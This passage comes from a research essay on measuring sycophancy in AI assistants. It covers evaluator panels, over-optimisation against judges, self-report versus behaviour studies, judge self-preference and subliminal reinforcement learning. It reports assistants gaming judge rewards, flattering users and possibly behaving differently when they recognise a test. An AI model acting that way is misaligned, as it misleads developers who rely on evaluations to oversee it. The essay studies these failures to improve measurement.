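In both columns, the selected candidate is more candid than the average candidate, whose true candor is 0. But the candidate chosen by the correlated evaluators gets a higher score than the one in the other column, although it is less candid. Disagreement between the evaluators doesn't reveal this. If their errors are normally distributed, the differences between their scores are independent of the average score, so they disagree about the selected candidate as much as they would about a randomly chosen one.

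A fifth evaluator not used in the selection might expose the problem. If its error is unrelated to the others', its expected score for the chosen candidate is 1.97, far below the panel's 3.20. If it also has the shared error c, its expected score is 2.95, so it would reveal only a fifth of the overstatement despite being held out.

The overstatement is greater when the candidates hardly differ in the trait. If all 100 are equally candid, the expected overstatement is 1.25 for the unrelated evaluators and 1.98 for the correlated ones. A developer choosing among several versions of an already well-trained assistant may be close to this situation.

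These formulas are hard to turn into a guarantee in practice. When Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to five reward models on math problems, averaging clearly reduced overstatement but improved the chosen answers only slightly. They also derived a version of the bound that estimates the error variance from two anchors and doesn't need the sub-Gaussian assumption. With 80 problems for the estimate, the allowance for sampling error was about .61, far larger than the median variance estimate of .017. In all 855 configurations, the resulting guarantee was no better than the limits of the scoring scale. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of replies.

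### Where the comparison with four unlike methods breaks down

The argument about identification also applies to questionnaires, judge ratings, flip rates and activations. Even if the methods respond to the trait with different strengths, we can add h to the trait and subtract a suitable multiple of h from each method's error without changing any score. The other formulas apply less well to these methods.

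Averaging two methods' scores or measuring their disagreement makes sense only on a common scale. If a judge rating falls from 3.1 to 2.6 while the flip rate falls from 30% to 20%, we can't tell from these figures whether the two methods agree about the size of the change. Dividing each score by its spread makes the units look alike, but a unit of one score may still represent more sycophancy than a unit of the other. Afrin and Shihab require developers to calibrate scores that lack equal units against a common target, which for sycophancy would be the trait the developer is trying to measure. Psychologists have the same difficulty with human raters. In *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014) test whether different methods share a scale before comparing their means.

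A single correlation ρ also suits a panel of similar judges better than four different methods. Koch, Schultze and colleagues (2014), in *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods*, distinguish interchangeable methods, such as several students rating one teacher, from structurally different ones, such as self-ratings and parents' ratings. They explain that each kind requires its own statistical model. Four structurally different methods have six pairwise error correlations. Self-report and judge rating might share most of their error while the flip rate shares none of it, and an effective number based on the average correlation would not show this.

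The bound for the best of K fits a developer who picks one of several finished models, apart from the problem of scale. It fits training less well, because reinforcement learning does not search a fixed set of candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares reinforcement learning with choosing the best of n replies, using KL divergence to measure how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Choosing the best of n replies stays close to the original, and the divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

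A related bound does cover trained models. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if rewards are sub-Gaussian under the original model, the expected gain in reward grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence from that model. For the best of n samples, this divergence grows roughly with log n, so the bound has the same form as √(2v log K). According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), penalizing divergence may not prevent over-optimization if the error in the reward has heavy tails, but a bounded or light-tailed reward can. A rating from 1 to 5 is bounded, but its error can still span the entire scale.

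Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches in which each new candidate depends on earlier scores. The extension holds only if the errors still average zero and have light tails given all earlier candidates and scores. Repeated training can violate this condition by moving the model toward replies on which the evaluators are systematically wrong. For the same reason, a developer can't assume that a ρ estimated on the model's current replies will hold after training.

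### From levels to changes

A developer usually wants to know whether training has changed a trait. A simple model of each score, before and after training, is

score = α + λ × trait + error

where α is the score at a trait level of zero and λ is how strongly the score responds to the trait. Subtracting the earlier score from the later one has the advantage of removing constant biases. A judge that rates every version half a point too high still gets the difference right. But training may also change α, λ or the error, and the difference then includes those changes.

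Koch and colleagues therefore advise researchers to establish that α and λ stayed the same before interpreting a change in the mean as real. Moriarity, Mac Giollabhui and colleagues (2024) warn in *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the ASEBA Youth/Adult Self-Reports* that otherwise part of the difference may come from changes in the measure's properties. For example, character training could lower every answer on a sycophancy questionnaire by .8 points without changing the model's behavior.

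Psychologists check for this by examining whether a questionnaire's items keep the same relations to one another in a large group of people. A developer comparing one old model with one new model has no such group. Even a large group wouldn't expose a shift that affects all the items as a real change would, because the two produce the same data.

Agreement about trait levels also doesn't guarantee agreement about changes. In *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022) followed 259 college students for about a year and a half. The students and people who knew them well rated the students' traits up to four times. Self-reports and other people's reports correlated strongly at the start, but none of the 17 measures of change correlated significantly between the two. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality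 Trait Change* similarly found that nearly all the effects of life events appeared only in self-reports or only in other people's reports, although the two agreed well about people's traits overall.

Random error may explain much of this. Suppose a trait has a variance of 1, and two methods measure it with independent errors of variance .25 on each occasion. Their scores correlate .80. If the trait then changes by amounts with a variance of .10, the change scores correlate about .17, because subtraction removes most of the trait variance and doubles the error variance. The finding shows that a high correlation between two methods across many models is weak evidence that both would detect a modest effect of training. It doesn't show that either group of reporters was wrong, because the students' average scores barely moved.

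### What each pattern of change leaves open

Suppose a developer has trained an assistant on a judge's rating of sycophancy, and that rating has improved. What the other three methods do narrows the possible explanations, but several remain:

| Scores that improve | Explanations in which sycophancy fell | Explanations in which it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rating only | The change is confined to the kind of reply the judge rated, or the other methods are too imprecise to detect it | The assistant learned what this judge rewards |
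| Self-report and judge rating | The change affects ordinary conversation but not the factual questions in the flip test, and the activation direction no longer fits the new weights | A candid manner affects both scores |
| All four | The assistant is less sycophantic in general | The assistant behaves differently when it recognizes a test, it has become stubborn, or optimization favored errors in all four scores |

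When only the judge rating improves, the obvious suspicion is over-optimization. But the lack of improvement on the other methods is informative only if they are precise enough to detect one. If the flip rate falls from 30% to 25%, with 150 initially correct answers in each of two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. The samples could also easily show no drop when the true rate has fallen by that much.

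An improvement in both self-report and judge ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on how the assistant uses words. If the errors in the two changes correlate at .8, the two methods provide only as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. The developer could have another model rewrite the replies in neutral prose and then ask the judge to rate them again. If the improvement disappears, it probably came from the style of the replies. If it remains, the flip test may have covered the wrong situations.

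Improvement on all four methods rules out errors peculiar to one of them, but a change in a different trait could still produce it. An assistant that has become stubborn may describe itself as independent, get good ratings from the judge, keep its answers under pushback and have activations further from the sycophantic direction. Testing whether it corrects a wrong answer after seeing good evidence would reveal the stubbornness. Campbell and Fiske required measures to discriminate between traits. Applied to changes, this means the developer has to measure traits that the training should have left alone.

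Four improved scores can be weaker evidence that sycophancy has fallen if the developer optimized for them. Suppose all four scores improve in 80% of the cases where sycophancy has really fallen and in 5% of the cases where it hasn't. Seeing four improvements then multiplies the odds of a real reduction by 16. If the developer instead trains on all four scores and discards every version that doesn't improve on all of them, four improvements might appear in 95% of the cases with a real reduction and 75% of the cases without one. They would then multiply the odds by only about 1.3. The scores can be identical in both situations, so to weigh them a reader needs to know which ones the developer trained on or used for selection.

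## How far the methods agree across existing models

Most evidence on agreement between methods comes from assistants that companies have released. These have all been through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and shape its manner after its initial training on text. Post-training favors some of the same qualities that questionnaires and judges measure, and developers rarely disclose every score they trained on or used to choose a version. Correlations across released models therefore don't show how well the methods agree when developers haven't optimized for the qualities being measured. Base models, which haven't been through post-training, can't easily provide that baseline, because their questionnaire answers mostly failed to converge when Serapio-García and colleagues tested them.

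### What post-training does to self-descriptions

Han and colleagues gave their two questionnaires to six base models and the post-trained version of each, then tested which trait scores predicted whether a model was post-trained. With the other scores held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in openness multiplied the odds that a model was post-trained by about 4.4. The same increase multiplied the odds by about 2.1 for agreeableness and 0.3 for neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not significantly predict post-training. Post-trained models also answered more consistently under repeated prompting on every trait except agreeableness.

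The post-trained models' answers also fit together better than the base models' answers. In the post-trained models, self-control scores rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably related to self-control. Han and colleagues note that the post-trained pattern mostly resembles findings on people. But a habit of picking the more admirable answer would also produce this pattern, because self-control and calm are both admirable. Schmit and Ryan suspected such an "ideal-employee factor" in job applicants, and a questionnaire alone can't distinguish it from a coherent personality.

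A much larger survey makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, and four of the five dimensions collapsed into one, with correlations of at least .92. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that post-training had moved scores toward socially desirable traits.

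Such uniform answers create the restricted range that Campbell and Fiske warned about. A low correlation between self-report and behavior could then mean that the questionnaire never measured the trait, or that post-training removed the differences it used to detect. The wording of the items may be another cause. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original human items could not adequately describe language models, but items adapted for the models could.

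### Self-reports compared with ratings of replies

One remedy is to write a questionnaire for language models from scratch. Contreras (2026) wrote one and gave it to 25 models from 17 developers, as reported in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*. (The study has circulated under two titles and is the source of the 25-model matrix mentioned earlier.) The questionnaire's 300 items are based on twelve tendencies that researchers have documented in language models, including sycophantic agreement, refusal and hedging. Of these items, 240 are statements rated from 1 to 5, and 60 are scenarios with four possible responses. Each model answered each item 30 times, always in a new conversation.

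A factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, reduced the 240 statements to 100 items measuring five traits:

- responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user, structured replies and enthusiasm
- deference, which covers treating instructions as fixed and withholding judgment
- boldness, which combines originality with confidence
- guardedness, which covers caution and refusal
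- verbosity, which covers unrequested detail, disclaimers and offers to continue.

Deference is the closest of these traits to sycophancy, though it is broader. All 25 models rated themselves low on deference, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale. When Contreras split the 30 runs in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically on every trait, with correlations of at least .965.

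To see how the models behave, Contreras wrote or adapted 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for restaurant recommendations that invites an opinion without requiring one. Each of the 25 models answered every prompt five times, which produced 2,500 samples. Three language models rated the samples on the five traits, but none rated replies from its own provider's models. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the samples, nearly all of which received at least two ratings.

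Averaged over the five traits, human ratings and judge ratings of the models correlated at .51. Self-report correlated at only .09 with the human ratings and .13 with the judge ratings. For some models, self-report and human ratings differed widely. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly less guarded than the average model on self-report, but people rated it the most guarded of nine models that Contreras profiled in detail. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the least guarded of the nine on self-report, but people rated it slightly more guarded than the average for all 25 models.

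Unreliable human ratings could produce low correlations even if self-reports were accurate. Contreras therefore repeatedly split each model's human ratings into two halves and checked how well the halves agreed, which gives an estimate of reliability. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities then estimates what the correlation would be without random error:

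| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation corrected for random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 | .71 |

Guardedness is the most informative trait. People rated it more reliably than any other trait, and their ratings correlated .63 with the judges', but the models' self-reports did not correlate positively with either. The comparison can tell us little about deference, because the models' self-reports hardly differed and human and judge ratings did not reliably agree.

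Verbosity looks like the exception, with a corrected correlation of .71, but the evidence is thin. With 25 models, none of the five uncorrected correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, and confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only .12 with the average word count of a model's replies, which a program can measure without a rater. Word count is a partial test because the questionnaire's verbosity items also cover disclaimers and offers, but the result doesn't support the idea that models accurately report the length of their answers.

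### What human ratings can anchor

These comparisons use human ratings as the standard for checking the other methods. People have an advantage in this role because their errors don't come from the weights of the assistant or of a judge model. If a judge model has learned to associate a certain phrasing with helpfulness, a person who dislikes the phrasing can expose the mistake.

However, the human ratings used as the anchor in this study were not very reliable. Two people who rated the same reply often disagreed, especially about responsiveness and deference. Averaging over many replies helped, but for verbosity and deference the averaged ratings still had a reliability of only .31. Contreras also notes that the 20 prompts may not have drawn out every trait well. When the analysis used only the four prompts written for guardedness, the correlation between rated and self-reported guardedness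 rose to .35, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

People and judges can agree and still be wrong, because both read the same replies, and a reply that sounds cautious without being cautious could mislead both. The correlation of .51 shows that the ratings contain stable differences between models, which a good self-report could predict, but it doesn't show how much of those differences comes from the trait.

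People's preferences may also have shaped the models that the raters see, as when OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A new group of raters is a separate source of scores from the judge, but if they like the same things as the people whose reactions guided training, their scores will share some of the error that training exploited.

### Could one trait explain all three scores?

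Responsiveness showed a different pattern from the other traits. Self-report correlated .53 with the judge ratings but only .18 with the human ratings, although the two sets of ratings correlated .59. Contreras asked whether a single common factor could produce all three correlations.

Suppose each score consists of the common factor plus its own unrelated error. Let a, b and c be the loadings of self-report, judge ratings and human ratings on that factor, all between 0 and 1. As in the multitrait-multimethod model, two scores correlate by the product of their loadings:

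self-report with judge = ab

judge with human = bc

self-report with human = ac

Multiplying the first two correlations gives ab²c, which is b² times the third. Since b² can't exceed 1, the third correlation must be at least as large as the product of the other two:

self-report with human ≥ .53 × .59 ≈ .31

The observed .18 is lower than this. To reproduce all three correlations exactly, b² would have to be about 1.7, meaning the common factor would explain 170% of the variance in the judge ratings.

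Random error in the human ratings can't explain the shortfall in this model, because it would lower c, which reduces the human–judge and human–self-report correlations in the same proportion. The shortfall would be explained if self-report and the judges shared something that people don't. For example, if judges and people reflected responsiveness equally well, self-report should correlate .18 with both. Its correlation with the judges is .53, and the extra .35 would have to come from a second shared source.

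With only 25 models, though, chance could also produce the shortfall. When Contreras resampled the models to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval ran from .36 below the bound to .07 above it, so the data don't rule out a single factor. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 for this trait gave a p-value of .042, which is suggestive but would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits.

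An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of .04 between self-reported responsiveness and human ratings, and concluded that no single factor could produce the results. Contreras then found that the analysis had failed to reverse the scores of items that count against their trait, including 11 of the 29 on responsiveness, before averaging them. Correcting this raised the correlation to .18 and weakened the evidence against a single factor from a formal rejection to a hint. The main finding, that self-report and human ratings agree only weakly, still held.

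When Contreras controlled for reply length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-report and judge ratings rose from .53 to .67, so the second source, if it is real, isn't one of the obvious features of style. (For verbosity, the judges did rely heavily on length.) Contreras suggests that training may have given the judges and the models under test a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, when a developer sees self-report and judge ratings improve together, the improvement would at least partly reflect that standard.

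### From questionnaires to behavior in tasks

Ratings of replies still depend on a reader's impression. Han and colleagues instead compared questionnaire scores with behavioral measures in twelve post-trained models. Besides the sycophancy test with moral dilemmas, they used a card game, a test of implicit bias and a test of honesty. In the card game, the model is told that most cards earn points and some lose points, then decides how many of 32 to turn over. In the bias test, it pairs names from two social groups with good or bad attributes. In the honesty test, it states its confidence in a factual answer, then states it again when reviewing that answer. One score compares the initial confidence with the model's accuracy, and another compares the two stated confidence levels.

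Research on people gives an expected direction for the relation between the trait and the task in each pair. For example, more extraverted people take more risks. Han and colleagues checked whether the relations in the models had the same direction. Only about 24% of the relations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The larger models did better, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

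They also prompted models to adopt an agreeable persona. This strongly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often they conformed to the user's opinion (p = .67). This difference is hard to explain if both scores measure a single tendency to please.

The design made it unlikely that self-reports would correlate with behavior, however. The study tested for relations within each model, across its 27 runs under different settings. These settings may barely change a model's lasting tendencies, in which case most of the variation in its questionnaire scores is noise. The questionnaires were also very general. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares most of its authors with the earlier study, points out that in people, too, broad personality traits rarely correlate more than about .20 with a specific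 behavior.

They therefore replaced the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an action from a person's attitude to it, the perceived expectations of others, a sense of control over it, and the intention to do it. Each question names the behavior and the situation. For example, they asked the model whether it intends to flip cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is a cautious type. In people, intentions measured this way correlate about .47 with behavior.

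Kocielnik and colleagues tested eleven models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Each model answered self-report questions and then did the task in the same conversation, with no instruction to be consistent. The questions for each task came in two opposite versions, such as one describing loss-averse play and one describing gain-seeking play. Each version was run under 27 settings, which gave about 54 observations per model and task. The average correlation between self-report and behavior on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty was .40. For Big Five questions given under the same conditions, the correlation with behavior on these tasks was at most .07.

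The .40 leaves out implicit bias, where the correlation was −.59. With all four tasks included, the average was .25. Models that more firmly stated an intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. A developer can still use a reversed relation for prediction, but only if they know about it in advance. A developer who took the models' stated intentions at face value would have picked the more biased models.

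The correlation also varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an average correlation of .75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −.53. If one model's self-reports predict its behavior, a developer can't assume that another model's will, even if both come from the same company.

### When the questionnaire is no longer in view

When a model does a task just after a questionnaire, its answers are still in the conversation and it can read them. The questionnaire may also act as a hint, since a model that was just asked about a cautious way of playing might play cautiously for that reason alone. This overlap between methods is far more direct than the one between staff and teammates in Campbell and Fiske's assessment study.

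Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by moving the task to a new conversation with the same settings. They also checked how far a model's answers and behavior in one arrangement predicted its answers and behavior in the other:

| Task | Self-report with behavior, one conversation | Self-report with behavior, separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
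| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

Most of the relation remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy because the questionnaire changed the conformity it was supposed to predict. As the last two columns show, the models described themselves in fairly similar ways in both arrangements, but their behavior with the questionnaire in view was unrelated to their behavior without it. In some models the two were negatively correlated, with a correlation of −.96 for Qwen 235B.

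Only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive relation when the results for all tasks were pooled. Claude 4.5 Haiku fell from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. The honesty result is the best evidence that a self-report can reflect something lasting in a model, because the two measurements came from separate conversations. But it may be a special case, because a question about how a model handles confidence is closer in form to a task that asks it to state its confidence than a question about card games is to a series of card choices.

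Kocielnik and colleagues placed one of 30 character descriptions in the prompts for both the questionnaire and the task. Self-reports became more consistent across conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but no model that had lost the relation between self-report and behavior recovered it. For sycophancy the correlation was .09, and for honesty it fell from .53 to .38. These results don't predict the effects of character training, which aims at a deeper change than a prompt makes, but they show that more consistent self-reports aren't evidence of more consistent behavior.

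### Why simulated personas agree so well

The methods agree strongly in one setting. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* had models play well-known fictional characters and public figures, and measured each persona with a questionnaire, choices between options in everyday scenarios, and open-ended answers that a judge rated. Across 75 personas, the questionnaire scores for a trait correlated on average .80 with the scenario choices and .71 with the judged answers.

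That agreement is far higher than any found in the studies of models' own traits, and the setup explains much of it. All three methods start from the same persona material in the prompt. If the material portrays a hot-tempered character, the model can draw on it in the questionnaire, the scenarios and the open answers. The methods also involve little actual behavior. The open-ended prompts ask the persona to recount how it has behaved, and the scenarios ask what it would do. Both are closer to self-description than playing a card game is. This may be why personas look consistent here, even though a persona prompt barely affected conformity in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

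The study also had an independent measure of the characters' traits, from votes by users of a website called the Personality Database. When the prompt contained only samples of a character's dialogue, the persona's behavior profile correlated between .65 and .78 with its own questionnaire profile across the four models tested, but only between .47 and .55 with the users' votes. When the prompt stated the character's traits outright, the two sets of correlations were nearly the same, at .89 to .93 with the questionnaire and .84 to .91 with the votes.

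Part of the gap in the dialogue condition may come from errors in the votes, which covered only broad traits. But the gap would also appear if a model misread a character from a few lines of dialogue and carried the same misreading into all three methods. The methods would then agree with each other but not with the public's view of the character. According to the study, its checks can't rule out such a bias, and agreement is a sign only of internal consistency.

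Other studies have compared models' self-reports with observers' assessments of them. *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined chatbots designed to have particular personalities. Kocielnik and colleagues cite it as finding that the chatbots' self-reports diverged from the personality that people perceived in conversation. Huang and Hadfi (2025) used observer agents, which are language models that assess another model, and Han and colleagues cite the study as evidence that survey answers often diverge from open-ended behavior. An observer agent is a judge in the sense used here, so of these two studies, only the first compares self-reports with the assessments of human observers.

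### Uninformative self-reports or mismatched comparisons

The cases behind these correlations differ, which is one reason why the numbers seem to conflict:

| Study | What varies between the cases | Methods compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 25 models | self-report and human ratings | .09 on average |
| Han and colleagues | settings within each of 12 models | self-report and task behavior | direction right in 52% of significant relations |
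| Kocielnik and colleagues, one conversation | settings and question versions within each of 11 models | specific self-report and task behavior | .40 on three tasks |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, separate conversations | the same | the same | .53 for honesty, −.07 for sycophancy |
| *Evaluating Persona Consistency* | 75 personas | self-report and scenario choices | .80 |

Only the first row is about which models have more of a trait. Correlations within one model, like those from the prompted questionnaires of Serapio-García and colleagues, can't show that its self-report is useful for comparing it with other models, because each model might use the rating scale differently.

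The low figures may mean that self-reports carry little information about behavior. Contreras's study supports this interpretation because its traits came from the behavior of language models and its questionnaire was highly reliable, so borrowed human concepts can't be the whole explanation. The result for guardedness also supports it, since people and judges agreed about that trait but the models' self-reports still didn't match. So does the finding that persona prompts changed what a model said about itself but not its conformity.

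The other possible explanation is that researchers asked about the wrong things in the wrong circumstances. The best evidence for this comes from the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, where one kind of question produced .40 and the other almost nothing, even though the models, tasks and conversations were the same. Contreras's data also suggest a mismatch. The 60 scenario items and the 240 statements were both self-report and were written for the same twelve tendencies, but their rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. If a model's answers depend that much on the form of the question, survey results may differ from chat behavior because of the survey format. Contreras grants that survey prompts may elicit a "survey-taking" persona.

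The mismatch explanation fits self-reports of honesty, where answers to specific questions predicted behavior in a separate conversation. It doesn't fit self-reports of sycophancy, where answers to specific questions predicted behavior only while the model could still see the questions. A developer should therefore give little weight to an assistant's statement that it doesn't tell users what they want to hear, unless earlier tests on that assistant have shown that such statements predict its behavior in new conversations.

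Neither reading settles what post-training contributed. It may have taught models to describe themselves favorably without changing how they act, or it may have reduced real differences between them until only noise was left. Measuring both self-report and behavior in the same models before and after post-training could separate these explanations. Han and colleagues compared questionnaire answers across the six pairs, but they ran the behavioral tasks only on post-trained models. Their results show that the self-descriptions changed, but not how much of that change came with a change in behavior.

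## Language-model judges as raters and as the source of reward

Experiments that measure a model before and after training can show whether its behavior changed along with its self-description. In many of them, a language model supplies the reward or example answers for training, and the same model or a similar one then rates the results. If the same error about what counts as candor affects both the training and the ratings, the training will appear to have worked even when it hasn't.

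### Errors that judges share

A developer who doubts one judge can add a second from another company, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (On questions with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.) Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

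In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure the similarity of two models by how much their mistakes overlap beyond chance. They find that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with an answer key, which a rating of sycophancy doesn't have. The claim that judges also share errors about traits is therefore an inference, but it is plausible because they learn what candor sounds like from much the same text. If it is right, a panel of judges from several companies is equivalent to only a few independent judges, and their agreement adds little evidence.

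### Whether judges favor their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output. It matters because developers often train an assistant on answers or rewards from the same model that later rates it. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers can't establish a bias, since those answers may be better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to hold quality constant. Two separate models scored the answers of 20 models to 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and answers within .25 points of each other counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answer with an equal one by another model, once in each order. The measure of self-preference is

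(rate of picking its own answer both times) − (rate of picking a designated answer both times)

The second rate comes from comparisons between two other models' answers, one of which the researchers designate as the target.

LongCat-Flash-Chat favored its own answers most, picking them both times in 74.1% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored its own answers most, at 19.3% against 42.2%. Eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them, and three scored near zero. A score near zero doesn't always indicate fairness. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer both times in only 0.7% of comparisons and picked the designated answer equally rarely, which suggests that the order of the answers decided almost every choice.

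Yang and colleagues intend the subtraction to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers. But the designated answer is arbitrary, so a judge that favors long answers and also writes them would still score as self-preferring. They also rely on two language models to define equal quality, and those models' scores for the same answers had a rank correlation of only .66. It may not matter much to a developer whether a judge favors answers because they are its own or because of their style, since an assistant trained on its ratings would learn the style either way.

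In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose constraints for a story instead of writing one, to remove differences in writing style. Each model repeatedly picked 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence constraints on the story's events, style, characters or setting. The same ten models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Although the wording of each item was the same whichever model picked it, a simple classifier identified the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

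Seven of the ten judges scored their own sets higher on average than other models' sets, although they were not told which sets were their own. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's sets among the best. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each model's choices and how harshly each judge scored. When they excluded two judges that barely varied their scores, the estimated self-preference was .003 points. With those two included, it was .18 points, but this was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for differences in bias between judges, which were considerable.

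The two studies show that judges differ, and together they don't support a general rule that judges favor themselves. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge on the kind of material it will rate.

### What a label does to a rating

Telling a judge whose work it is rating has a more consistent effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues matched sets that a judge had scored about equally without knowing their source. The judge then rated each set twice, once labeled as its own selection and once as another language model's. Half of these labels were false.

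| Who really chose the set | Average score with the label "own" | Average score with the label "another model" |
|---|---|---|
| the judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, while the true source changed it by at most 0.02. All ten judges gave higher scores under the label "own". Compared with the unlabeled ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the other label lowered them.

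Story ingredients are very different from sycophancy, so the effect on a trait rating could be smaller or larger. But a transcript can contain a label that nobody added, such as when the assistant mentions its name or the company that made it. If character training makes an assistant talk about itself more often, a judge from the same company may score the new version differently for that reason alone. Deleting names before the rating is an easy precaution.

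### What agreement with people establishes

Researchers usually answer doubts about judges by comparing the judges' ratings with people's. Yang and colleagues did this for their definition of equal quality. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and the researchers checked whether pairs that the two scoring models treated as equal also fell into the same group. The two classifications agreed for 79.8% of pairs, which is fairly good given that the researchers had picked close cases. But this result concerns general quality, and traits may be harder to judge, as Contreras's average correlation of .51 between judge and human ratings suggests.

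Even when a judge's ratings correlate .90 with people's ratings, the human ratings don't account for 19% of the variance in the judge's ratings (1 − .90²). Some of that variance comes from noise in the human ratings, and some from the judge's own error. This error may be harmless in a sample of ordinary replies, but training on the judge's score can teach the model to produce replies that the judge overrates.

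The comparison also covers only the replies that both people and the judge rated. Suppose a judge has learned that candid replies often contain the phrase "to be honest". If the phrase usually accompanies candor in the validation sample, the judge will agree with human raters there. Once training has taught the assistant to use the phrase everywhere, the judge may keep giving high scores after people have stopped doing so. A developer would have to repeat the human comparison on the trained model's replies to find out.

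### How one reward can change two scores

Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for low scores on a sycophancy rubric, then gives it a questionnaire, and both scores improve. A real reduction in sycophancy would explain this, but so would several features of the procedure.

The same weights produce the assistant's replies and its questionnaire answers. Rewarding the assistant for writing "I see this differently" to users may therefore also make it more likely to deny on the questionnaire that it tends to agree with people.

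This is easier when the rubric and the questionnaire share wording. The disagreement items in Rehani and colleagues' scale, for example, could serve as a questionnaire if they were rewritten in the first person. An assistant that has learned to produce the rubric's language has also learned much of the language of a good questionnaire answer. The overlap is greatest when the training prompts include questions about the assistant itself, as they often do in character training.

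The rater used after training may also resemble the judge that gave the reward. If it is the same model, it will overrate the same features, and the correlated errors that Kim, Garg and colleagues found suggest that even a model from another company may overrate some of them. Contreras's tentative result for responsiveness suggests there may be a similar overlap between judges and the models they rate.

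### A preference that passes through nonsense words

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's scores alone can change what a model reports about itself, using an extreme case in which the scored text has nothing to do with the trait. The name refers to earlier findings on subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output, such as a list of numbers, doesn't mention it.

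The students in this experiment were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and rules kept the names of the relevant animals out of the lists. The judge was a copy of the student's original model that had been given a preference for one animal, such as elephants, through a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the logarithm of the probability that it would have written the list itself, not by a rubric.

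The training method was group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning. The student makes eight attempts at a prompt, and the method standardizes their scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. The student never receives the judge's text, so the preference can reach it only through the relative scores of its own attempts.

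A student may drift toward elephants for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's preference. Kim and Choi therefore trained the students in pairs from the same starting point, one with an elephant judge and one with, say, a tiger judge. They measured each student's preference B as the log-probability of answering "elephant" minus the log-probability of answering "tiger", averaged over 40 items. The effect of the judge is half the difference between the two changes:

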